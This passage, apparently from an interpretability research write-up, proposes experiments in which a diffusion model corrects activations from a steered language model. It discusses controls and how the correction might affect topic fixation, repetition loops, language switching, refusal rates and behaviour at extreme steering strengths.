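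Keeping the concept equally strong takes care, because a judge's concept score also falls when the text collapses. Researchers could instead measure the activation's component along the steering vector after any adjustment, then compare the adjusted model with an unadjusted one steered at a lower strength that gives the same component. As a control, they should also try moving the steered activation equally far in a random direction, similar to the random vectors used in the language experiments.

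The adjustment probably affects each failure differently. The diffusion model handles one token at a time, without the surrounding text, so it can't detect that an activation about the Eiffel Tower, which would be normal in a travel guide, is out of place in a business plan. Topic fixation should therefore persist. Loops may become rarer if abnormal activations help to start them. But once repeated text sustains a loop, the activation for each word may be normal, so the adjustment would have little to correct.

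If the adjustment reduced language changes, that result would be harder to interpret. The diffusion model learned from FineWeb, a collection of mostly English web pages, so it may treat Chinese as abnormal and pull any Chinese text towards English. Researchers could test for this bias by applying the adjustment to unsteered answers in Chinese. Web pages also contain few refusals by AI assistants, so the adjustment might suppress refusals whether or not steering caused them. To check this, researchers could measure how often the unsteered model refuses harmful requests with and without the adjustment.

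The method probably has an upper limit on steering strength too. At extreme strengths, where the output no longer depends on the prompt, the diffusion model would receive inputs unlike its training data. If it failed to restore the text, its own errors could be the cause, so the result would be weak evidence about why the language model broke down.
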